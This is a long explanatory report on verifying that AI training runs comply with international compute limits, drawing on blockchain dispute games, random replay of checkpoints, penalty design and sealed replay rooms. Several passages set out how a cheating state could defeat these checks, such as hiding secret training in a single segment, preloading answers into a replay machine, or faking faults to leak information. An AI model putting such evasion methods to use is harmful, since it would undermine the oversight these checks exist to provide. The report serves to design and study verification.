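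Allowing a margin also makes secrecy harder. Comparing hashes can confirm an exact match but can't show whether two results are close, so someone has to see the actual numbers, which for a training run means the weights. Shavit notes that a zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing that two hashed checkpoints lie within a given distance of each other without revealing either one. Shavit's trusted cluster could also make the comparison.

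A margin might work best as a first test, with an exact replay for unclear cases. A result within the measured margin could pass. Two rivals could independently calculate the worst-case bound from a public standard, so they would have little to argue about if a result fell outside it. Anything in between would need an exact replay on the prover's type of chip or in an emulator. For language models, the worst-case bound is 100 to 1,000 times the measured margin even in FP32, and nobody has yet measured this gap for a training step in the low-precision formats that developers use.

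## Do random checks and penalties that deter a paid provider also deter a state?

A verifier that replays a whole training run does as much computation as the prover, even if it accepts approximate matches. Commercial networks avoid most of this work by checking a small share of jobs and fining a provider caught cheating far more than it could have saved. The provider accepts this penalty in advance by depositing a stake. A state probably wouldn't, so a treaty would need another penalty or a much higher chance of detecting cheating.

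### How large the penalty has to be

Yao and colleagues calculate the penalty for TAO, their dispute protocol with error margins. Suppose an honest run of a job costs a provider C, and a cheap substitute, such as running a smaller model, costs C′. The customer pays the same fee for both. Let d be the chance that the network catches a cheat, e the chance that it wrongly penalizes an honest provider, and S the penalty.

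| Provider's choice | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Run the job honestly | fee − C − e × S |
| Cheat | fee − C′ − d × S |

Honesty pays better when the saving from cheating, C − C′, is less than (d − e) × S. The penalty must therefore satisfy:

S > (C − C′) / (d − e)

If cheating saves a provider $1 million and the network catches 5% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter cheating. If the network also wrongly penalizes 1% of honest providers, the penalty has to exceed $25 million. If it penalizes honest providers as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough, because cheating doesn't raise a provider's chance of being penalized.

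The chance of catching a cheat, d, depends mainly on the share of jobs that are checked. In TAO, volunteers may challenge a result, and the network also audits some results at random. If these checks together cover 5% of jobs and miss one in 1,000 of the cheats in those jobs, d is 4.995%. The provider must deposit at least the penalty, S, because the network can't take money it doesn't hold.

This condition covers only cheating that saves money. Yao and colleagues also consider a provider that carefully alters an answer, but they set this case aside because in their experiments such attacks cost far more than the fee. That makes sense if the fee is the provider's only income.

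### Who checks when nobody cheats?

If the penalty works, nobody cheats, and people who check results find nothing, so they stop checking. Cheating then becomes profitable again. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Suppose checking a job costs $1,000 and exposing a cheat earns $100,000. Checking then breaks even when 1% of results are false. If fewer are false, checkers lose money and leave, so cheating tends to settle at around 1%. Arbitrum cites research that found the same pattern in rollups, where the only stable outcome without a payment for checking is for people to vary their behavior at random. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) likewise describe cheating some of the time as the best strategy in most existing decentralized systems.

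Truebit, the system by Teutsch and Reitwießner, deals with this by planting errors. The Solver, which does the computation, prepares both a correct answer and a false one, and a random draw occasionally requires it to submit the false one. Anyone who reports the planted error wins a jackpot, and the Solver pays no penalty. Checkers can't tell in advance which answers contain planted errors, so they have a reason to check all of them. If the same error is reported k times, each report earns the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1), so one person gains nothing by reporting it under two names.

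Planted errors could also show whether a treaty's inspectors were doing their jobs. The parties would need a sealed record of each planted error, made beforehand. Otherwise, a state could claim that a real violation had been planted as a test.

Some designs instead pay people for proof that they ran the computation, whether or not they find an error. But one person can run it once and collect under many names. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, calculate how many independent operators such payments can support. If each operator uses one name, and adding names doesn't reduce the total reward, the maximum is:

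1 + 2 × (cost of an extra name) / (cost of running the computation)

On Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main chain, an extra name costs about $0.91 an hour, which supports at most two independent operators. Making each name's proof 16 times longer raises that maximum to 29.

Rewards for catching cheats can also weaken the penalty. Lee (2025) points out in *Hollow Victory* that a dishonest provider can use a second account to challenge itself and collect the reward. If the network confiscates a $10 million deposit and pays 90% of it to the winner of the dispute, the cheat loses only $1 million. A cheat without a second account can auction the right to win the dispute, and competing bidders will offer nearly the full reward.

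*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) recommends destroying part of the deposit and dividing the rest among all successful challengers. If the network destroys half and the cheat controls 40% of those challengers, the cheat recovers 20% of its deposit and loses 80%. The S in TAO's condition should therefore be the amount the cheat loses, which may be much less than the deposit.

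Two rival governments would largely avoid these problems, because each would want to know whether the other was secretly training a powerful model and would check without a bounty. The verifier's dilemma could return in an agreement with many members, where most might leave the checking to one or two capable governments and endorse results they had not checked themselves.

### Checking at random

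Zhang and Wang's protocol, Proof of Sampling, has a second provider repeat randomly selected jobs, rather than waiting for volunteers to check them. The network selects these jobs after the first provider returns an answer, and that provider can't know in advance whether its job will be repeated or by whom. If the answers differ, the other participants vote on who cheated.

Let p be the chance of a check, C the cost of the job, R the fee and S the penalty. The cheat may control some share r of the network, and it escapes if the network happens to choose one of its own accounts as the checker. Cheating saves C, but the cheat loses R + S if an independent provider checks the job. Honesty therefore pays better when:

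p > C / ((1 − r) × (R + S))

These networks can deter cheating with few random checks because the penalties are large. If a job costs $1, the fee is $1.20 and the cheat controls 10% of the network, a $100 penalty means the network needs to check only 1.1% of jobs. With a $1 penalty it needs to check about 51%, and if cheats lose only the fee, 93%.

Gensyn proposes a similar method for training with Verde. One provider does the whole job and commits to several checkpoints. The blockchain then picks one segment at random for a second provider to replay. The penalty for cheating is far larger than the fee.

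Random checks and penalties work well against a lazy provider. If it skips 10% of the segments, it saves about 10% of the computation, and one random check has a 10% chance of catching it. If it skips 1%, both figures fall to 1%. In either case, a penalty slightly larger than the cost of the whole job is enough to make skipping unprofitable.

A malicious provider may gain as much from one false segment as from many. Suppose it plants a backdoor worth $10 million by changing the data in one segment out of 100. One random check has a 1% chance of finding the change, so the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it.

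*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes lazy providers from adversarial ones. An adversarial provider may do more work than an honest one, such as completing every step correctly and then reporting a different final answer. Checking a few steps won't expose this, so the protocol repeats some jobs in full. That gives good protection over thousands of small jobs, but a state might train only a few very large models and need only one of them to break the rules.

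### What a sample can miss

If a share f of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f. All of k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

This table applies the formula to a run with 10,000 segments:

| False segments | Chance of detection with 30 checks | Chance of detection with 300 checks |
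|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 100 (1%) | 26% | 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3% | 26% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.3% | 3% |

The 300 checks replay 3% of the run, between the 1% and 20% overheads that Shavit considered. They are likely to catch a prover who has falsified at least 1% of the segments.

But a prover could hide a great deal of training in a single false segment. It could train honestly up to checkpoint 5,000, continue in secret for as long as it liked, and record the result as checkpoint 5,001. If it then trained honestly to the end, 9,999 of the 10,000 segments would replay correctly. The verifier's chance of finding the false segment equals the share of the run it replays, so a 95% chance requires replaying 95% of the run. Shorter segments wouldn't improve these odds, and they would require storing more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, 10,000 checkpoints at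 12 terabytes each would already take up 120 petabytes.

The verifier would do better to combine random replay with a low-compute test of every segment. A long period of hidden training would probably change the weights far more than one ordinary segment does, and the memory test by Choi and colleagues might reveal a mismatch with the declared data. The prover could make each change in the weights smaller by spreading the hidden training over 100 segments, but 300 random checks would then have a 95% chance of catching it.

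As in Shavit's scheme, the prover must commit to its checkpoints before anyone selects the segments, but neither side should control the selection. Each government could commit to a secret number. Both would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the segments. If either chose its number at random, the other couldn't steer the result.

### The record on live blockchains

Genuine disputes on the main rollup networks appear to be rare. This may mean that the penalties deter cheating, but it doesn't prove that the system would work if somebody cheated. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* demonstrates the dispute game with real moves, but they come from Sepolia, a test network where no money is at risk.

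L2BEAT, a website that tracks the security of rollups, describes a live chain whose dispute game could not resolve any dispute correctly. The game's software predated an upgrade to the chain and could not compute the current blocks, so the chain depended entirely on an approved group to publish and challenge results.

Optimism has also found serious bugs in its dispute system. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* says that Optimism's developers assume the system contains bugs. They monitor disputes and can cancel a dispute game or restrict play to approved participants. An attacker would have to put up about 300 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to play a dispute to the end. *Vulnerability disclosure* describes another bug, for which Optimism relies on a security council to cancel an invalid game. People can still overrule the results of these automated systems.

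Under Arbitrum's old protocol, an honest party had to defeat challengers one at a time, so an attacker who wanted to cause delay and was willing to lose several deposits could hold up everybody's withdrawals for weeks. Arbitrum limited this risk by allowing only approved validators. The new protocol, BoLD, which lets anyone take part, went live on two of Arbitrum's main chains in February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025).

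BoLD runs all the challenges at once, so an attacker can no longer delay the outcome by making challenges one after another. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* gives the longest wait as two challenge periods, or about two weeks, plus two days in which a security council may intervene.

Anyone who publishes a result must deposit 3,600 ETH, and opening challenges at the two more detailed levels requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH. Arbitrum based the main deposit on the harm a delay would cause. In October 2024, its users had about $3.4 billion on the chain. At 5% interest, locking all of it up for an extra week would cost them about $3.3 million. The main deposit was worth about $9 million at the exchange rate Arbitrum used.

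Arbitrum also chose the deposits so that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every $1 that defenders spent. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required a deposit of a million ETH, or more than $2.5 billion. Defenders need deposits too, so Arbitrum couldn't make the deposits arbitrarily large.

The $9 million deposit would not deter theft by itself. If an attacker could steal the entire $3.4 billion with a false result, the attempt would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeded 99.7%. Arbitrum's security therefore depends on at least one honest party almost certainly noticing the false result, and on keeping the money locked until the challenge window closes, so that detection prevents the theft. A treaty could aim for near-certain detection too, but it can't take back what a state has learned by training a model.

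A treaty would also have to limit the delays caused by accusations. If an accusation stopped a training run while inspectors replayed it, a government could accuse its rival repeatedly just to slow the rival's training. The parties could limit the number of challenges, let training continue during an investigation, or make an unsuccessful accuser pay for the replay.

### What large decentralized training runs checked

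The largest decentralized training runs have not relied on full replay. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion weights, on computers from approved contributors. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect let strangers generate answers for reinforcement learning and checked those answers with TOPLOC. A smaller group of trusted machines updated the weights.

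Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, let anyone with suitable hardware contribute to its training. Participants proposed changes to the weights, and a validator tested changes on a small batch of data to see whether they improved the model's predictions. To check whether participants had trained on their assigned data, the validator also compared the improvement on that data with the improvement on other data. Participants whose changes helped more were paid more.

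Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate. That is more than 100 times the computation used to train Gensyn's exactly reproducible Open-1B and about half the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

This is impressive evidence that strangers can train a large model together, but the tests check whether a contribution is useful and reveal little about how the participant produced it. Someone who used twice the declared computation to find a better change to the model would pass and probably earn more. That matters for a treaty that limits training, because violators would do too much computation, whereas the usual cheat in a market does too little.

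### What a state gains and loses

This difference undermines TAO's condition. A state gains a more capable model from a violation, which saves it no money and may cost it billions of dollars. Yao and colleagues could set aside attacks that cost more than the fee, but a state would pay for such an attack if it gave it a military or economic advantage.

If G is the value of that advantage, L the loss a state would suffer if others exposed it, and d the chance of exposure, the violation is worthwhile unless:

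d × L > G

A customer knows what a provider will lose if caught cheating, because the provider's stake is already in an account and a smart contract can seize it without anyone's consent. Nobody can calculate a state's loss with similar confidence. It depends on whether other governments believe the evidence, whether they are willing to act, and whether their actions hurt the state. The state itself may underestimate the loss, and a leader who expects to fall from power without the new model may not care about it at all.

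If inspectors replay a run a year after it ended, the state may have used the model for a year before anyone accuses it. A very large advantage from the model might also protect the state from punishment. So d should include only detection that comes early enough for other governments to respond.

### Exposure as the penalty

Aumann and Lindell are more optimistic in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Cryptographers had usually assumed that participants would either follow a protocol while trying to learn each other's secrets or do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who cheats only when unlikely to be caught. They thought a company might behave this way to protect its reputation, and they expected the same in politics and diplomacy. Shavit later assumed this kind of adversary for treaties.

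Their definition requires a protocol to catch an attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, which they call the deterrence factor. The definition includes no fine or deposit, because exposure is itself the penalty. Designers can then use much more efficient protocols than they would need against an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught.

The Soviet Union's record gives this assumption some support. It joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge bioweapons program. That is how a covert adversary would behave when the chance of detection is low. But the Soviet Union also breached its 1972 missile defense treaty with the United States by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where satellites could easily see it. The United States discovered the radar in 1983. Exposure eventually mattered, but Soviet officials were able to deny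 the violation until 1989 because they had a plausible innocent explanation, that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

Exposure also does little harm to a state that cheats if only its rival sees the evidence. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) changes the covert model so that an honest party can prove the cheating to others. Under a treaty, a verifier might have to reveal secret weights or data to prove cheating, and a report of "failed" from a sealed cluster would convince only those who trusted the cluster.

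### Telling a fault from a violation

A replay can fail because a chip made an error, a disk lost a checkpoint, or the verifier used the wrong software version. A network can take the provider's stake whatever the cause, and providers can treat occasional losses as a cost of doing business. In TAO's equation, this cost is e × S, the rate of false convictions times the penalty. With a $20 million penalty and one false conviction per 1,000 jobs, it averages $20,000 per job.

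Governments could not treat false accusations as routine, and even very reliable hardware could produce many of them. If one honest segment in 10,000 fails to match because of a fault, and inspectors replay 300 segments from each run, about 3% of honest runs will include a failure. If one run in 100 breaks the rules and inspectors catch 95% of these, about three out of four failed inspections would then involve an honest prover.

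Aumann and Lindell distinguish between a participant that merely stops and one that provably cheats, because an honest participant's computer may crash in the middle of a protocol. But a prover could exploit this distinction by reporting a disk failure whenever the verifier selects its false segment. Rollups prevent this by making a party that fails to respond lose the dispute. A treaty would probably have to allow some lost checkpoints, but even ten permitted losses in 10,000 segments would be enough to hide one false segment.

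Verde's dispute game could help to identify real hardware faults. If a chip made one wrong multiplication, the game would locate the operator where the error occurred. The verifier could then insert the wrong value and check whether all later results followed from it. If they did, the fault would explain the entire mismatch. If the prover had instead hidden weeks of training in the segment, changing one operator's output would not make the records agree. The test works only if the prover kept operator hashes for the step or can reproduce the fault, and it would not settle cases of lost data.

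The parties could also agree that after a failed replay, the verifier would first repeat it on another machine, then check the neighboring segments, and make an accusation only if the prover could not explain the failures. Requiring several failures would greatly reduce false accusations if faults were independent. But a prover who falsified only one segment would also be much less likely to be accused, so inspectors would still have to investigate every unexplained mismatch.

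### What could stand in for a stake?

Each state could deposit money with a neutral country, which would return it only if inspections went well. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden model might accept losing billions of dollars. With a 3% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed 33 times the value of the violation to deter it.

Computer chips would be a more fitting deposit. If each side kept some of its permitted chips in data centers that the other could shut down, a violator would lose part of its ability to train the next model. States that import their chips could also lose access to new ones. Neither penalty would give leverage over a state that makes its own chips and keeps them at home.

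The other side's restraint could also serve as a stake. If one state cheats, its rival can resume training, and this threat is easier to carry out because nobody has to seize anything. But both states would then lose the safety they sought from the agreement, so the accuser might tolerate a small or uncertain violation. Smaller penalties, such as more frequent inspections or a delay before the next permitted run, would be more believable for such violations.

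None of these substitutes can be made 20 or 100 times larger than the gain, as a stake can in a marketplace. A treaty would therefore need a much higher chance of detection. If that chance were 95%, the loss a state expects from being caught would have to be only slightly larger than the gain. Random replay can't detect a single false segment that reliably unless the verifier repeats nearly the whole run, so the verifier would also need records from the chips, ordinary intelligence work, and tests of every segment that take little compute.

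## Who could be the honest party and the referee between rival states?

Somebody has to replay each segment that the verifier selects. In a marketplace, a second provider gets the program and data from the buyer and runs them on its own chips. When a state trains its own model, no outsider is equipped to do this. The rival government that wants the check doesn't have the code, weights or training data, and it may not have enough suitable chips. It would probably also like to steal the prover's secrets.

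Cankaya's system overview for MIRI makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The prover is a government that works with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret. The verifier is a similar alliance that tries to steal the prover's weights, code and data during inspections. Verde mainly has to protect the buyer from bad results, but an agreement between these parties has to protect each from the other.

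### Filling the network's roles

| Role | In a marketplace that uses Verde | Under an agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies the program | The buyer | The prover, which wants to keep it secret |
| Receives the commitments | The buyer | The verifier, through devices in the prover's data center |
| Repeats the computation | A second provider, for the whole job | Machines in a sealed room, for sampled segments |
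| Settles disagreements | A referee who has the program and data | Undecided, perhaps a third party's machine or human investigators |

Verde needs one honest provider, though the buyer needn't know which one. Newer protocols still rely on this assumption, including one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that requires at least one of two servers to be honest. A verifying government can instead build a machine it trusts and use that as the honest party, but the prover will see the machine as a likely tool for spying.

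Shavit proposes a trusted cluster with no permanent storage, which would have to satisfy both governments. Baker and colleagues divide the responsibility. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, while the prover controls the outer room, restricts all communication, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

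Cankaya recommends giving up on making chips that both sides trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and an inspector with an electron microscope would almost certainly miss the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the MIRI design, each government therefore relies on its own machine, and both can inspect the simple optical parts that connect the machines.

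### The MIRI replay room

The design starts with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through the cables between a group of AI chips and the outside world. A check then works as follows:

1. The taps hash the data as it passes and send the verifier only the hashes.
2. The prover keeps the data, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what it contains.
3. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in the prover's data center over a one-way link.
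4. The prover supplies the matching data to at least three small clusters in the room. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have one that they trust.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and tests whether the agreement allows it.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If these agree, a short result leaves the room, and both governments receive the same copy.

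The clusters use different hardware, software and suppliers, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

The prover must also be sure that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. The outgoing signal therefore passes through an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together. A splitter copies light without electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The prover calculates the hashes from its own copy of the data and compares them with the tap's. It also retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover has passed on the right hashes.

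Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Some fields in a network packet can take almost any value, so a prover could use them to smuggle out messages. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate and neither can control. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs testing in hardware.

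Taps like these suit inference better than training. Prompts and answers constantly cross the edge of a cluster, whereas a training run may send out very little until it ends. Cankaya expects monitoring training to require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its internal networks, which carry far more data. Without internal taps, the verifier would depend on the prover to submit hashes of its checkpoints during the run.

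### Using fast chips that nobody trusts

Replaying training takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for even their owner to secure fully. Cankaya therefore gives each side two kinds of machine. A fast one, built from ordinary AI chips, receives the inputs and does the calculation. A simple, slow one holds the prover's claimed result and compares it with the fast machine's result.

The simple machine never sends the claimed checkpoint to the fast one, so even if someone has tampered with the fast chips, they have to compute the checkpoint and can't just return a copy. This might also let the verifier use chips made by the prover or its allies, which helps if the verifier's own industry can't produce comparable ones.

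*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the MIRI design, warns that replaying ordinary training could occupy the entire data center, because thousands of chips exchange results at every step. If the software was designed for it, a smaller cluster can instead calculate each chip's share of the work in turn, as the replay tool for Open-1B does.

A rough calculation suggests that this would be manageable. A run at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be divided into 10,000 segments of 10²⁰ FLOP each. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 72 H100s could replay one segment in about an hour and 300 segments in 12 days. If reproducible software is five to seven times slower, 300 segments would take two to three months. Each of the three clusters would need this capacity, but together they would be tiny compared with a large data center.

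### Whose hardware runs the replay?

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the kind of agreement that might need these rooms. The United States and China delay creating superintelligence until 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, they move almost all AI chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. Replay there could run on hardware that the verifier trusts, or on hardware that only the prover trusts.

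| | Hardware the verifier trusts | Hardware only the prover trusts |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier's side can examine | Code, weights and data, inside the sealed room | Hashes of the inputs and outputs |
| What a match establishes | The declared program produced the declared result | The machine returned the declared result |
| How the prover might cheat | Declare a program that hides its purpose | Store the answer in the machine beforehand |
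| Main danger to the prover | Theft of secrets | Very little |

A machine the verifier trusts can test almost any rule the parties can write as a program. It can count the operations in a segment, identify the model, or search the training data for forbidden material. But the prover must load its secrets into a computer its rival built.

The danger depends on the size of the secret. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to limit hidden signals from a data center to less than a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a better training method would take 80 seconds. The replay room would therefore need much stricter protection than the data center around it, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The room would be easier to guard, though,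 because it might contain only three server racks.

If only the prover trusts the hardware, the verifier learns much less. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights and the prover trained it in secret for a month between checkpoints 5,000 and 5,001. The prover could hide a copy of checkpoint 5,001 in the replay machine, which would return it on receiving checkpoint 5,000 and replay every other segment honestly. Withholding the expected answer from the machine would not prevent this, because the machine would already have it. The copy would take up 840 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

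The verifier could try to erase the machine first. Cankaya describes filling its memory with random data and demanding random pieces back within a time limit. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives, which may also have spare capacity that the procedure can't reach. Even after a perfect erasure, the verifier would know only that the output can be reproduced from the committed inputs on a machine of limited size. Some researchers hope to separate inference from training by limiting the data and computation behind each output, but a training segment already starts from an enormous checkpoint.

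Zero-knowledge proofs, Cankaya's backup plan, could offer the assurance of trusted hardware without exposing the data. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates that at that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove enough random samples in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Anthropic's FlashProve is already much faster. But these systems prove inference, so a verifier of training would still need the room.

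### When a sampled segment fails to match

The MIRI design has no dispute game, so the following case is an analysis of what Verde's bisection would add. A prover has committed to all the checkpoints from training a model with 70 billion weights. The verifier selects the segment from checkpoint 600 to 601, which covers 100 training steps, and both the prover's cluster and the verifier's cluster replay it.

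If both clusters get the same result and it differs from the committed checkpoint 601, the prover's own machine has confirmed the mismatch, so bisection isn't needed to establish it. Bisection would help only to trace a hardware fault, and only if the prover had kept detailed records of the original run.

Suppose the verifier's cluster finds a mismatch and the prover's cluster doesn't. At least one cluster is wrong, and each government will blame the other's cluster. In Cankaya's design, such a disagreement blocks the result and triggers an investigation. The third party's cluster could break the tie, but only governments that trusted that country and its hardware would believe its result.

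Verde's dispute game fits this situation. The clusters could settle it as follows:

1. Each signs and sends the hashes of its state after each of the 100 steps, about 3 kilobytes in total. They match up to step 41 and differ at step 42.
2. Each sends hashes for the 10,000 operators in step 42, about 320 kilobytes. The first difference is in the output of a matrix multiplication, and the inputs are identical.
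3. A third party obtains the inputs, repeats the multiplication, and sees which cluster was wrong.

Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, roughly 90 million times fewer than the whole segment in the earlier calculation. A laptop could do it in seconds, so the third party doesn't need its own cluster. Any other government with access to the inputs can repeat the check and confirm the ruling, which no longer depends on one neutral country's reputation.

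The third party also needs to see much less data:

| What the third party repeats | What it has to see |
|---|---|
| The whole segment | The code, a starting checkpoint of 840 gigabytes, and the training data |
| One matrix multiplication | About 67 million weights, or 0.1% of the model, and the numbers they multiply |
| One entry of the product | 8,192 weights and 8,192 other numbers |
| One multiplication and addition | Two factors and the running total before and after |

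For the last two rows, the clusters have to continue the search inside the matrix multiplication, as in Truebit's game, and commit to each tensor with a Merkle tree instead of a single hash. Both clusters also have to round identically and perform operations in the same order. If their results matched only within a margin, as in TAO, a committee might have to judge the difference. Two rivals would be unlikely to let each other hold a majority on that committee, so its neutral members would decide every case.

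Bisection doesn't reduce the amount of replay. Verde's referee can avoid running the job because two providers have already run it, but under an agreement, somebody must still replay the full segment to discover a mismatch. A verifier that does this on its own trusted machine already knows whether the results match, so it needs bisection only to convince somebody else. Bisection also can't help if the prover fails to produce the data, or if the prover follows the declared program but the program itself breaks the rules.

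Losing a dispute wouldn't prove bad intent either, since the losing cluster may have a faulty chip. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or cheating. Bisection would fit early in that series because it reveals little and would quickly expose a false accusation.

### What one disputed operation gives away

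Secrecy was a minor concern in the design of the network protocols. Verde's referee sees everything the buyer supplies, and TAO assumes open models, which any challenger can download and run.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) comes closer to what a state would need. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model that the company wants to keep secret. The company divides the model's layers into blocks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The customer chooses a range of blocks and training steps, and a sealed area of a chip re-runs only those. Rival states wouldn't trust the chip, but they could still send a replay room one block of layers at a time, so that it never held the whole model.

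Even a single operation can be revealing, depending on where in the training step it occurs:

| Disputed operation | What the third party might learn |
|---|---|
| Looking up the numbers that represent each token | Part of the training text |
| Matrix multiplication | The model's dimensions, some of its weights, and traces of the training examples |
| Routing tokens to experts | The number of experts and how the model chooses among them |
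| Updating the weights | The optimizer's settings, including how large each adjustment is |

A dishonest verifier could choose which of the prover's data to expose. If its cluster deliberately gave a wrong answer at a particular operation, the search would end there, and the prover would have to produce that operation's inputs. The verifier would lose the dispute but might learn what it wanted. About a thousand disputes, each over a different 0.1% of the weights, could expose an entire model. A marketplace discourages this by taking the liar's stake.

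The parties could keep the final check in the sealed room and announce only which cluster was wrong, but other governments would then have to trust the room. Narrowing the dispute to one multiplication and addition is a better compromise, because the parties could publish the four numbers involved without giving away much. They would have to add a secret random string to each number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could work out a 16-bit number from its hash by trying all 65,536 possible values.

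### How a deliberate fault leaks a bit

Comparing the clusters' results before releasing them also creates a way to leak information. Suppose the verifier has programmed its cluster to look for a certain training method in the prover's code and to give a wrong result if it finds that method. The cluster can't report what it finds, but the wrong result makes the results disagree. No result is released, and from this the verifier learns that the prover uses the method.

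Cankaya, drawing on earlier work in cryptography, counts this as one leaked bit per event and proposes limiting how many faults can occur before the machine's owner comes under suspicion. The limit would have to be strict, because which checks fail also carries information. With 300 checks and at most three faults, there are about 4.5 million possible patterns, enough to send 22 bits. That is far too little for a model's weights, but enough to answer 22 yes-or-no questions about how the prover trains its models.

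A prover can also fake failures to sneak the results of forbidden work past the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. The prover could send out about one kilobit a day by choosing where each failure interrupts an answer.

### Would states accept it?

Optimists point to arms control. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Nuclear scientists have also built systems that analyze radiation from a warhead and give the inspector only a yes or no. The United States and China would each be prover at home and verifier abroad, so both would benefit from rules that protected the prover.

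Companies are already building some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot system for repeating computations, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo also reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Both sources have a stake in the field, since Amodo builds the equipment and Astral Codex Ten's author has recommended grants to organizations working on it.

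Sceptics can point to the many problems that Cankaya leaves open, such as how to install the rival machines, power them and load new software without creating a leak. Harack and colleagues expect technical and political barriers to limit agreement on some AI activities. But their main example is mobile devices such as weapons, and they think research now could reduce the costs and security concerns of verification in general.

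The nuclear comparison also favors the sceptics more than it first appears. An inspector who X-rays a container learns roughly what is inside but does not acquire a missile, whereas a replay room would hold a working copy of the prover's model that someone could steal.

A treaty that capped training might make model weights less worth stealing, because every permitted model would be smaller than the best existing ones. But it would make training methods more valuable, because if neither side may use more computation, the side that uses it more efficiently gets the better model. A description of those methods could be short enough to leak from the room in minutes.

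## What does a correct replay leave unproven?

If every segment the verifier selects replays correctly, in a room that leaks no information, the verifier has good evidence that the declared program produced the declared checkpoints. But that program may still violate the agreement, and the prover may have trained another model on the same chips the week before.

Baker and colleagues organize verification around these gaps, asking whether declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, whether known data centers did any undeclared work, and whether there are data centers nobody knows about. A prover can cheat by getting past only one of these checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. For example, if replay catches 95% of false declarations but inspectors would find only 30% of secret data centers, a prover that wants to cheat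 will build a secret data center.

| Question | In a marketplace | Under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared program produce the declared result? | Verde answers this if one provider is honest | Replay answers this for the sampled segments |
| Do the rules allow that program? | The buyer wrote it, so yes | Somebody has to examine the prover's code and data |
| Did the chips run anything else? | The buyer has no reason to ask | The verifier has to account for all the chips |

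### What Verde certifies

Gensyn states in its FAQ that Verde shows the declared model and data produced an output, but not that the model is correct. Gensyn compares this to the signature on a check, which confirms who signed it but not whether the check will clear. If a language model invents a fact, Verde will confirm only that the model produced that output.

A correct replay shows that the training run matched its declaration, which is all a buyer needs from the protocol. A buyer who orders a badly designed model and receives exactly that model has no complaint against the provider. Under an agreement, however, a correct replay could prove a violation, for instance if a developer honestly declared a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who declares training data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hopes that nobody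 notices.

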